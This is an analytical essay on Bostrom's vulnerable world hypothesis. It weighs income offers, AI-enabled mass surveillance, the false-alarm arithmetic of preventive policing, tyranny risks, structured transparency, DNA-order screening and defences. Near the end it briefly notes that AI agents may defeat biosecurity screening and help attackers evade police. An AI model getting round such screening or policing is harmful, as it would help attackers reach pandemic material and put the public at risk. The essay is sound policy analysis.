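Threats can do harm even when nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person who threatens to mistreat many animals unless someone who cares a great deal about animals pays them. The person threatened must either let the animals suffer or give money to something they consider worthless. Either way, they would probably think the world worse than if the other person had never existed. People with the best values may also be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it is worth trying hard to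 prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

A defender of the general offer can reply that governments already spend money to make people less dangerous. Few people object to treatment for drug addiction on the ground that it also reduces burglary. This reply holds as long as the benefit is open to everyone and the government doesn't give more to people who pose a greater danger.

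Some reasons to share widely have nothing to do with weapons. An extra $1,000 usually does much more for a poor person than for a rich one. Hobbes's rule that people should claim only as much liberty as they would allow others seems fair regardless of who can kill whom. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that nobody can be confident which moral view is correct, so it makes sense to give a small share to each view that such a share would almost fully satisfy.

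These reasons would be just as strong if nobody could build such a weapon. A government that relied on them could set the size of the offer in advance and would have no reason to change it in response to a new threat. Any reduction in the number of attackers would be an extra benefit of a policy already worth its cost. However, a fair and affordable offer may be far smaller than one that would satisfy 7,999 people out of 8,000.

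### What might reduce the wish to attack

Nobody has devastated civilization alone, so the closest evidence comes from smaller attacks by individuals, such as lone terrorists and school shooters. Brooks and Barry-Walsh (2022), in *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence*, argue that sorting such attacks into terrorism and everything else hides what they have in common. They use the term "lone actor grievance-fueled violence" for attacks in schools, workplaces and other public places, whether or not the attacker had a political aim. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* (2022) describes earlier comparisons that support this view. In those comparisons, a sense of grievance was a common theme among lone terrorists, assassins and school shooters, and many attackers had gone through a crisis shortly beforehand.

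This is mildly encouraging for a general offer, because a government can try to settle grievances and help people in a crisis. But a grievance can be very personal. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, a case study of a shooting at Aarhus University in Denmark, found that the attacker had several grievances. He also had a deprived background, a history of rejection since childhood, a grandiose personality, violent fantasies and signs of depression. The data could not show how much each of these contributed. More money or better schooling might have helped with the deprivation, but it is hard to see how public policy could have changed his grandiose personality.

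The evidence on mental illness is mixed. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (2024) describes a systematic review that found no support for a general link between mental health problems and terrorism, but some evidence of higher rates among lone attackers. The Aarhus case study cites a comparison in which lone terrorists were 13.5 times as likely as members of groups to have a history of mental illness. *Radicalisation in adolescents* (2024) cites a study that found schizophrenia in 8% of lone terrorists, a higher rate than among members of terrorist groups or the general population.

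The same article describes a review of 25 studies of radicalized adults. The share with mental health problems ranged from zero to 57%, partly because the studies defined such problems differently. Among the 1,705 people in studies with known sample sizes, 14.4% had a confirmed diagnosis.

These figures put a rough upper limit on what treatment could achieve. Suppose the 8,000 people willing to use the weapon resembled the adults in the review, and perfect treatment stopped everyone with a diagnosis from attacking. About 6,850 would remain. Even at 57%, the highest rate in the review, 3,440 would remain, well above the 1,200 at which the risk in the table begins to fall. The true effect would be smaller, because some people with an illness would attack for other reasons. But people who want to destroy civilization might be ill more often than ordinary extremists, which would raise the limit.

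Mental illness is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Allely and Zappalà (2026), in *The complex interplay between mental health and extreme forms of violence*, note that some severe disorders may raise the risk of violence, especially alongside substance abuse, past aggression or stress. Most people with a psychiatric diagnosis never commit a violent act. This is a reason to offer treatment to everyone who needs it, since singling out the ill as suspects would wrong many harmless people and might discourage them from seeking help.

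Isolation is another common factor. *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters* (2025) lists it as a known risk factor for mass shooters, assassins and lone terrorists, but adds that researchers still have much to learn about how it affects them. Isolation may lead some people to violence. It may also result from the hostility or illness that makes them dangerous, in which case company alone would not change much.

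This evidence describes attackers, but it doesn't show how many attacks a government would prevent by settling grievances, reducing isolation or treating illness. Measuring that would require comparing similar people who did and didn't get help. Attacks are so rare that the comparison would need an enormous number of participants. If one untreated person in 100,000 became an attacker, a trial with a million people in each group would have, on average, ten attackers without treatment and five with a treatment that halved the risk. That difference could easily arise by chance. The editorial *Grievance-fueled violence* (2023) calls the lack of empirical research the field's major limitation.

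Programs that work directly with extremists usually start much later. *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* (Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues, 2025) examines psychological help for people already involved in violent extremism. The aim is to get them to leave a group or give up violence, and sometimes to abandon their extremist identity. A lone holder who has joined no group and broken no law would probably never enter such a program. Public health care and income support could reach that person even if no one suspected them, but only if they accepted the help. Support during a crisis might do more good than a permanent income, but someone would first have to notice that the person was in trouble.

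## Preventive policing and what it would have to achieve

Since no offer would satisfy everyone, the other option in premise 4 is preventive policing, which would stop the remaining plotters before they attack. If these plotters have never made themselves known, the police can find them only by watching everyone.

Bostrom says that preventive policing's chances of success depend on how long a weapon takes to prepare, how much of the preparation an observer could see, and whether it looks different from things people should be free to do. The police would have many chances to notice five people working for a year, but few to notice one person putting together glass, metal and a battery, who might seem to be mending a lamp. Even so, he thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly deal with a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

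### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive monitoring with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how a government could use such a system.

The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station reviews the feed. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for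 an investigation. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized clip, and the authorities receive the full recording only if at least ten vote to investigate.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly a seventh of what it would cost to pay everyone $1,000. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This assumes that the system works as intended.

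A frightened government without such a system might detain people on suspicion instead. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to some unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. A milder policy would only keep suspects away from the necessary equipment or make them wear tags. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A 1% threshold could produce about that ratio, with up to 99 innocent people among every 100 detainees.

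### What AI has done to the cost of watching

Cameras have been common for decades, but no government could employ enough people to watch all the footage. AI is removing this limit. In a March 2026 essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of having AI watch the footage from all of America's 100 million security cameras. Good open models cost about 10 cents per million tokens, the units of model input. Processing one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame, would cost about $30 billion a year, or roughly $300 per camera. Patel adds that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year.

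A freedom tag would need more than one frame every ten seconds. At one frame per second, the same calculation gives about $3,000 per person per year, more than 20 times Bostrom's figure. If prices kept falling tenfold a year, the cost would drop to his figure in about 16 months. The calculation excludes sound, storage, data transmission and the tags themselves.

Equipment can now cost far more than analysis. *MIT to Become Hotbed of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, cites a report that MIT is spending over $3 million on more than 500 AI cameras. Each camera costs about $6,000, as much as 20 years of analysis at Patel's price. The specifications suggest that the cameras can detect loitering, crowds and face masks, and can classify people by age, gender and clothing color from up to 35 feet away.

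Local authorities in China are equipping millions of old cameras with vision and language models, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. Police can then search footage by typing a description, and software can analyze behavior automatically. The upgrade follows a 2024 directive issued after violent attacks and shifts the network from identifying people after an event to monitoring how they behave.

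Some companies say they can also detect intentions. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports on a Beijing exhibition of cameras that, according to their makers, measure suspects' vital signs and "core motivation". A preventive system would need something like this, but the claim comes from firms that sell the equipment. Nobody has carried out the kind of attack that matters most here, so there are no real examples for training software to recognize the preparations.

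In the United States, the government can already buy much of the data. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

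Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own deal with the department did not explicitly prohibit the use of purchased data. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post by someone at OpenAI, replied that both sides understood the deal to rule out domestic mass surveillance, including with purchased data. The post conceded that how the parties carry out a contract matters more than its wording. Patel doubts that companies' refusals can hold for long, because Patel expects freely available models to be good enough to watch a camera feed by 2028. After that, the main barrier to mass surveillance would be the public's expectation that its government doesn't do it.

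### How many attacks it could miss

Bostrom guesses that 8,000 people would be willing to use the weapon. If they all tried, the police would have to stop about 99.99% of the attempts for only one to succeed on average. Even then, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If a single success would end civilization, and society will accept only a 1% risk of that, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 800,000 chance of succeeding, so the police would have to stop about 99.9999% of attempts.

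Policing can fail more often if the weapons are less deadly. The first three rows of this table show how reliable policing would have to be to keep the expected death toll below about 1.2 billion, Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes that would devastate civilization | Share of 8,000 attempts the police must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | more than 85% |
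| 12 million | 100 | more than 98.75% |
| 120 million | 10 | almost 99.9% |
| Everyone | 1 | about 99.9999%, for a 1% risk |

These figures are for 8,000 attempts in total. If there were 8,000 every year, stopping 99.9999% would leave a risk of about 1% a year, which adds up to about 63% over a century.

No single check is likely to be that reliable, but several together might be. Three independent checks that each stop 99% of attempts would together stop 99.9999%. Controls on materials could be one of them. But the checks would have to fail for unrelated reasons. In the Panopticon, officers see only the feeds that the software flags, so they would also miss any plotter the software failed to flag.

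### How many innocent people it would flag

Mass surveillance could also flag many innocent people. Suppose a system screens 8 billion people once, flags 99% of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch 7,920 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter, ten times the ratio Bostrom thinks a terrified public would accept. Each flagged person would have only about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter, too low for detention even under the 1% policy. To reduce the ratio to 100 innocent people per plotter, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of innocent people.

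It would also miss 80 plotters. The operators could catch more of them by treating weaker signs as suspicious, but they would also flag many more innocent people. The table shows how many, assuming that the system gives each person a suspicion score and that the scores of plotters and of innocent people follow two bell curves of the same width. The first row is the system just described, and the other rows show the same system with lower thresholds for suspicion.

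| Share of plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | 8 million | about 1,000 |
| 99.99% | about 1 | about 360 million | about 45,000 |
| 99.9999% | almost certainly none | about 2 billion | about 250,000 |

Real scores would not follow these curves exactly, and the results are sensitive to the curves' shape at the extremes. But whatever the exact shape, when one person in a million is a plotter, a system reliable enough to prevent the worst attacks will flag a very large number of harmless people unless it is far more accurate than the one in this example.

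A defender of the Panopticon can reply that a flag would lead to further investigation rather than imprisonment. If officers cleared 99% of the 8 million innocent people flagged, 80,000 would remain under suspicion, about ten per plotter. But if the officers also wrongly cleared 1% of the plotters, the number who escaped would double to about 160.

The workload also depends on how often the system makes these mistakes. The tags would monitor people all the time, so 0.1% might be the share of innocent people flagged each day. At 15 minutes per case, 8 million cases a day would keep about 250,000 officers busy for eight hours. If the errors were random, the system would flag almost a third of humanity at least once a year. Most of these people might only have to answer a question through the tag, which is a much smaller wrong than detention, but the police would be watching them as they answered.

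### Every country, and in advance

Monitoring most of the world might not be enough. A country with 1% of the world's population would have about 80 of the 8,000 willing people. If it refused to monitor its population and every other country stopped every attack, about 80 attempts would still go ahead, as many as if every country stopped 99% of attacks. Plotters from elsewhere could also move there. If one use of the weapon could kill billions, even an unmonitored country of a million people would be a serious danger, since it would have about one willing person.

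Bostrom therefore argues that with such a weapon it would be unacceptable for any state to opt out of preventive policing, even a well-run one that did so to protect its citizens' constitutional right to privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other countries would need some way to compel it to take part, so he thinks some vulnerabilities require strong global governance as well as policing. He adds that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one dominant superpower to impose the policing on everyone in an emergency.

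Governments would also need many years to build a reliable system, but a dangerous discovery might give them only days or hours of warning. Bostrom doubts that the world can be relied on to reach an agreement once the danger is obvious. Nuclear war was a widely recognized threat during the Cold War, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

One answer is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch on the rest. He quotes Sanchez's (2013) warning about compulsory home cameras that the police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took power. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic.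 China's 2024 directive is a small example of how attacks can speed up surveillance.

Bostrom calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon. He says almost nothing in the paper about the possible drawbacks because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor.

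### Tyranny and dissent

The most serious objection is that a despot could use the system to stay in power forever. A world government would make this worse, because no other country would be left to show that people could live differently. Patel points out that tyrannies have sometimes fallen because their own forces disobeyed. In 1989 the East German border guards refused to shoot people trying to cross the Berlin Wall. AI police that always obeyed would remove this check.

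How much this matters depends on how likely the world is to be vulnerable. Suppose that building the system carries a 5% chance of lasting tyranny, and that it would prevent 90% of the cases of devastation that would otherwise occur. If tyranny and devastation were equally bad, the system would be worth building if the chance of devastation without it were above about 6%. If tyranny were ten times as bad, because it lasted forever while civilization could recover from devastation, the threshold would be about 56%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but two people who agree about how dangerous the weapon is could still disagree about whether to build the system if they differ on how bad lasting tyranny would be.

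Monitoring could also do harm under a government that was not a tyranny. Bostrom notes that an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and that people who thought everything they said was recorded might become bland and cautious. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, but the cameras used to detect bomb-making could also record people planning a protest.

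A democracy can decline under these conditions without a coup. After an attack, a government might use emergency powers to restrict the speech and meetings that opponents need to compete in elections. It might build security agencies that outlast the threat, or win votes by treating its critics as allies of the terrorists. Each of these is plausible, but its effect is hard to measure because serious democratic declines usually have several causes. Counterterrorism can therefore harm the political system as well as the rights of suspects.

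Recent programs give some support to this worry, since governments have used AI monitoring to protect themselves as well as the public. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026) describes how the Chinese Communist Party increasingly relies on AI to manage threats to its rule, and warns that this may create new vulnerabilities. When Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network in November 2026, they said its purposes were fighting crime and safeguarding national security (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

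Other critics object to the politics of the hypothesis. Sears (2020) proposed "existential security" as a framework for the survival of humanity, and Hobson and Corry (2023) asked in their title whether such security means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Ćirković shares the fear of totalitarianism but thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures would increase the risk of totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper, but somebody has to judge how large the threat is, and a government that wants more power has a reason to exaggerate it. Patel gives the example of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the American government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency interpreted "relevant" so broadly that it collected practically every phone record in the country.

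### Whether more power brings more security

These objections set freedom against safety. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, argue that unlimited powers can make people less safe as well as less free. In their model, a government chooses how harsh its measures will be, and the community from which terrorists might come chooses how much to help, for example by reporting suspicious behavior. Harsh measures prevent some attacks directly but make the community less willing to help. If a crackdown would prevent ten attacks but lose information that would have prevented fifteen, the number of attacks rises by five.

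In the model, even a government that understands this doesn't hold back, because its operations are secret. The community reacts to the harshness it expects, so a government that showed restraint would gain no extra help. The more a government fears losing office over an attack, the harsher it becomes, even when this increases the risk of one. Dragu and Polborn cite a study of more than 800 elections, which found that a terrorist attack with at least one casualty raised the chance of a change of government by 20.3%.

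A known legal limit solves the problem by making restraint believable. Dragu and Polborn prove that even the government can be better off under limits slightly stricter than it would choose for itself. They don't prove that much stricter limits would help. Their result also depends on how much the police need the community's help, so it applies well to ordinary counterterrorism, which relies heavily on tips, and less well to a Panopticon that could monitor nearly everything. Lone plotters may not belong to any such community, though relatives and colleagues might still notice something.

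Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slides into totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people, which in turn seems to justify more surveillance. Whether this would outweigh the benefit of surveillance depends on the share of attempts it stops. If it stopped 30%, a 43% rise in the number of attempts would cancel the benefit. If it stopped 99%, attempts would have to increase a hundredfold. Partial monitoring could therefore easily do more harm than good, while near-total monitoring is more likely to prevent attacks but would also give a despot the most power.

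### Showing only what is needed

The main reply to the danger of tyranny is "structured transparency", designing a system to reveal only the necessary fact, and only to someone authorized to know it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. The dog can indicate whether a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else about its contents, whereas a guard who opens the bag also sees the owner's letters and medicine.

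The paper describes three obstacles. First, someone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Second, useful facts usually come with private ones, as when a driver's license shows a name and address to a doorman who only needs to know the holder's age. Third, an overseer appointed to prevent abuse learns even more than the people it oversees, so the overseer needs oversight too.

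Trask and colleagues break the solution into five parts. Applied to the freedom tag, these would be:

- Input privacy: computers analyze the video without anyone being able to watch it, including the people who run the computers.
- Output privacy: an officer who receives an alert cannot use it to work out what else the wearer did that day.
- Input verification: the officer can confirm that the recording came from a real tag and that nobody faked it.
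- Output verification: outsiders can check that the approved program produced the alert.
- Flow governance: nobody can change what the system looks for, or who sees the results, without the consent of everyone entitled to a say.

Cryptographers have invented methods for several of these parts. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted, though even simple tasks take a lot of computing. Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several parties so that none of them sees the others' data, but they must exchange many messages. Either method would make analyzing video from 8 billion people more expensive. In 2020, Trask and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use.

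Some of that software now exists. *Syft 0.5* (2021) presents a platform that combines several of these methods. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes how similar tools could let small organizations audit information they cannot see, which would help with watching the overseer. These tools are for sharing and analyzing data, and are still far from a system that monitors a whole country. Hong Kong relies on older kinds of safeguards. The police say they will keep personal data for no more than six months and that officers will review whatever the software flags, but the public has to trust them to do so.

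Structured transparency would reduce the harm of a false alarm, because an officer would see much less of an innocent person's life, but the number of false alarms would still depend on how accurate the software is. Trask and colleagues deliberately leave open what the system should look for and consider only how to enforce a rule that people have already chosen. A dog trained to detect explosives can't search for banned books, but operators could instruct a general-purpose AI model to look for almost anything.

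Much therefore depends on who can change the instructions. Bostrom suggests requiring the permission of several independent parties. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of falling under a despot's control. If these chances were independent, the despot would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling all five. They may not be independent, since a coup might capture all five at once. Any one of the five could also block an urgent change when a new weapon appeared and the world had only hours to respond. Letting any three approve a change would make the system faster but raise the despot's chance to about 1 in 120, again assuming independence.

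## Limiting access, building defences and combining the options

A general offer would lower p, the chance that a holder attempts an attack in a given year, and preventive policing would stop some of the remaining attempts. Neither changes how many people can attack or how much harm each attack does. Premise 4 leaves out two responses that could: keeping the means of attack scarce, and building defenses that make attacks less deadly. Bostrom considers both and concludes that neither is a general solution, because each works against some technologies but not others. Premise 4 depends on the stronger claim that neither would help enough against the particular weapon in question.

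### Scarce ingredients

The best precedent for limiting access is the control of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear bomb needs. Because this material is hard to make, governments can guard the existing stocks and watch the plants able to make more, instead of watching everyone who has studied physics.

This depends on production staying difficult. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make production easier, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive.

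Controls on fissile material are practical because a bomb can't work without it, few organizations can produce it, and few people have a legitimate use for it, so trying to buy some is suspicious. In the easy-nukes story, the bomb needs glass, metal and a battery, but factories everywhere make these things and buying them isn't suspicious. They would also be in every home before anyone learned of the danger. If the average household had enough glass for 100 bombs, confiscating 99% of it would still leave enough for one bomb per household, so the number of holders would hardly fall.

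### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biology lies somewhere between these cases. Companies make DNA to order for researchers, who use it to develop medicines and much else. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy published by the think tank Institute for Progress, compares DNA synthesis with more than 200 other places to stop a biological attack and calls it the most promising. Only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, and an order for it is much better evidence of a customer's purpose than an order for ordinary laboratory equipment. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds screening, so they are not neutral.

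The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an estimate by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt that about 30,000 people have the skills to assemble a virus that could cause a pandemic. If all of them could also get the materials, and p were one in a million a year, there would be about one attempt every 33 years. With 3 million such people, there would be about three a year. Screening is meant to keep people with the skills from becoming holders.

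Screening of nucleic acid orders has been patchy so far. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe a test by MIT researchers in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order that screening should have stopped. An industry consortium objected to the test. IFP acknowledges a heated debate about such methods but says that several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, also found screening inadequate. Companies have had little reason to improve, since each pays for its own screening while everyone benefits.

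American guidance was voluntary from 2010. A framework issued in 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened orders, but it relied on the companies' own statements that they did so, and a new president ordered its replacement in 2025. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that a government institute has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

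It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is a serious gap if the worry is a person acting alone. A later administration could also revise it. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate and House proposals into one law covering every supplier, and hopes it will pass early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

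Other countries matter as much, because a third of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in China and only a quarter are in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that access to the American market may do more than diplomacy to spread screening. IFP knows of one German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

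Screening can be useful even if some companies don't do it. In IFP's model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because an attacker can easily find one that doesn't. The benefit grows quickly above 50% or 60%. IFP's target is for 80% of companies to screen and for 90% of those to recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests. If buyers couldn't tell which companies screened and chose at random, those figures would stop about 72% of dangerous orders. If half of the buyers gave up or were arrested after each refusal, and the rest kept trying, about 44% would eventually succeed. If every refusal ended the attempt, 28% would. Screening at this level would therefore cut the number of people who got the material by a factor of roughly two to four.

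Fear of getting caught could add to this. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. But car thieves want to make a profit and stay out of prison, while a person who expects to die in an attack has less to fear from an investigation. An arrest before the attack would still stop them.

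Screening may also become less effective. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say that new laboratory techniques have made the usual kind of screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may defeat many current systems unless developers update them. They remain optimistic about better tools, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust enough, even though they have promoted it for years.

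### Protection before danger

Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. This policy can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. Suppose a weapon would arrive in 2040 and a defense against it in 2050. Delaying the weapon by five years and bringing the defense forward by five would eliminate the ten years in which the weapon exists without a defense.

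In biology, Bostrom would speed up the monitoring of disease outbreaks but hesitate to speed up the development of DNA synthesis machines. He would prefer a few closely monitored companies to supply DNA as a service, so that nobody could simply buy a machine.

The policy requires some idea of which inventions are dangerous before anyone makes them. Bostrom admits that it makes no sense if every ball drawn from the urn is a complete surprise, so he suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its color. Ćirković thinks people could do much better by mapping the whole space of possible technologies, as computer games do with their "tech trees", and locating the black balls in advance. He compares the mapmaker to a good mechanic, who can find the fault in a car without knowing every part in detail. He presents the mapping approach as evidence that policing and global governance aren't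 the only ways to stabilize a vulnerable world.

The comparison makes the mapmaker's job look easier than it is, since mechanics learn from thousands of broken cars and nobody has yet seen a black ball. A detailed map would also show potential attackers where to look. A rough map could still be useful. For example, we can tell that cheaper uranium enrichment would make nuclear weapons easier to build without knowing exactly what a weapon would look like.

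### Whether defenses can keep up

Some people hope to rely mainly on protective technology. "Defensive acceleration" means investing heavily in it, and "societal adaptation" is a broader term for changing institutions and infrastructure so that a dangerous capability does less harm once people have it. Both have a large advantage over policing because defenses work against attackers nobody has identified. Defenses against disease also help with natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if no attack comes.

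Clean indoor air is a good example. Filters and ultraviolet light can remove or kill airborne germs without anyone knowing which disease is present. If each infected person infects three others, an outbreak that starts with one case has about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halved transmission, the tenth round would have about 58. The outbreak would take 27 rounds, instead of ten, to grow as large. If each round lasted a week, vaccine makers would gain about four months. Cutting transmission by more than two-thirds would make the outbreak die out.

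Early detection helps for the same reason. When cases triple in each round, an outbreak noticed three rounds sooner is 27 times smaller. These figures assume that the disease spreads mainly through the air and that the measures work everywhere people meet, which would take years to install.

Good defenses might also discourage attacks, because an attack that would probably fail is less attractive to someone who wants to kill millions. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a plan that combines prevention, detection, tracing an attack to its source, response and recovery. But the United States is some way from having such defenses. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the country's system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threats. Commenting on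 the new screening policy, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness (quoted in 王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026).

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defensive acceleration, arguing that some emerging technologies, including biological weapons, appear much easier to attack with than to defend against. Vaccines have to reach people one at a time to stop an infection that spreads by itself. Scientists can now design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, but IFP notes that even the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the fastest in history, left poor countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Regulators and public attitudes can delay vaccination as much as the science does.

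This objection is strongest against defenses that begin after an attack. Air filters that are already running don't have to be deployed faster than the disease spreads. The balance between attack and defense also differs by weapon. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, so defenders against cyberattacks can sometimes move as fast as attackers. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons. Spreading people out would reduce the number of deaths per bomb, but it would mean abandoning cities, as the survivors do in his story.

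### Four factors multiplied together

The responses can be combined in one formula. If s is the share of attempts that the police intercept, and the rest all succeed:

expected successful attacks per year = N × p × (1 − s)

Multiplying this by the average harm per successful attack gives the expected harm per year. Each response reduces a different factor, so their effects multiply. The table is based on a million holders, a p of one in a million, and the assumption that each response cuts its factor tenfold.

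| Measure | Factor it reduces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on inputs | Holders (N) | 1 million | 100,000 |
| A general offer | Yearly chance of an attempt (p) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Preventive policing | Share of attempts that succeed (1 − s) | 100% | 10% |
| Defenses | Deaths per successful attack | 1 million | 100,000 |

Without the measures, an average of one attack a year succeeds, killing a million people. With all four, an average of one attack succeeds every thousand years, killing 100,000 people, or 100 a year on average. Expected harm is 10,000 times lower, although no measure is more than 90% effective. The police alone would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to achieve the same reduction.

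Tenfold cuts are optimistic. Screening at IFP's target level would achieve a two- to fourfold cut, and nothing in the research on lone attackers suggests that a government could reduce p by 90%. If each measure only halved its factor, expected harm would fall 16-fold. There would be one successful attack every eight years, and each would kill 500,000 people. That would be terrible, but far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization.

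### When the multiplication fails

The measures may share a weakness. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a single development, such as a much more capable AI system, defeats all four measures at once. That alone adds an average of 10,000 deaths a year, so the combination reduces expected harm about a hundredfold instead of 10,000-fold. Making each measure stronger would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining harm comes from the years when they fail together. AI agents that can get around screening make such a joint failure more plausible, since similar agents might also help an attacker avoid the police.

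The factors can also affect one another. If controls cut the number of people with the means of attack by 90%, but everyone who wanted to attack still obtained them by trying hardest, N would fall tenfold, p would rise tenfold, and the number of attempts would stay the same. Harsh policing could also raise p by radicalizing people.

The combination is also much weaker if a single successful attack would end civilization. Defenses then help only if they can make such an attack survivable. The other three measures would still reduce the expected number of successful attacks to one per thousand years, but civilization would have an almost 10% chance of ending within a century. Reducing that chance to about 1% would require cutting the rate of successful attacks by another factor of ten.

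Combining the options fails for a different reason in easy nukes. With 100 million holders and p at one in a million, there would be 100 attempts a year. Nobody could make glass scarce, and no known defence would save a city, so N and the harm per attack would stay roughly the same. Even if the other two factors were each cut tenfold, one city would still be destroyed every year. Premise 4 therefore holds here, and the only choices are to satisfy people or to control them. There are other options when a weapon depends on something scarce or when people can protect themselves from it.

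### The price in liberty

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that rules about AI should be no more burdensome than necessary, partly because they may backfire. By the same standard, the four measures differ widely. A general offer restricts nobody beyond the taxes that pay for it. Clean air and vaccine factories require no surveillance, and they may even protect liberty, since IFP expects that an attack in the near future would bring back lockdowns.

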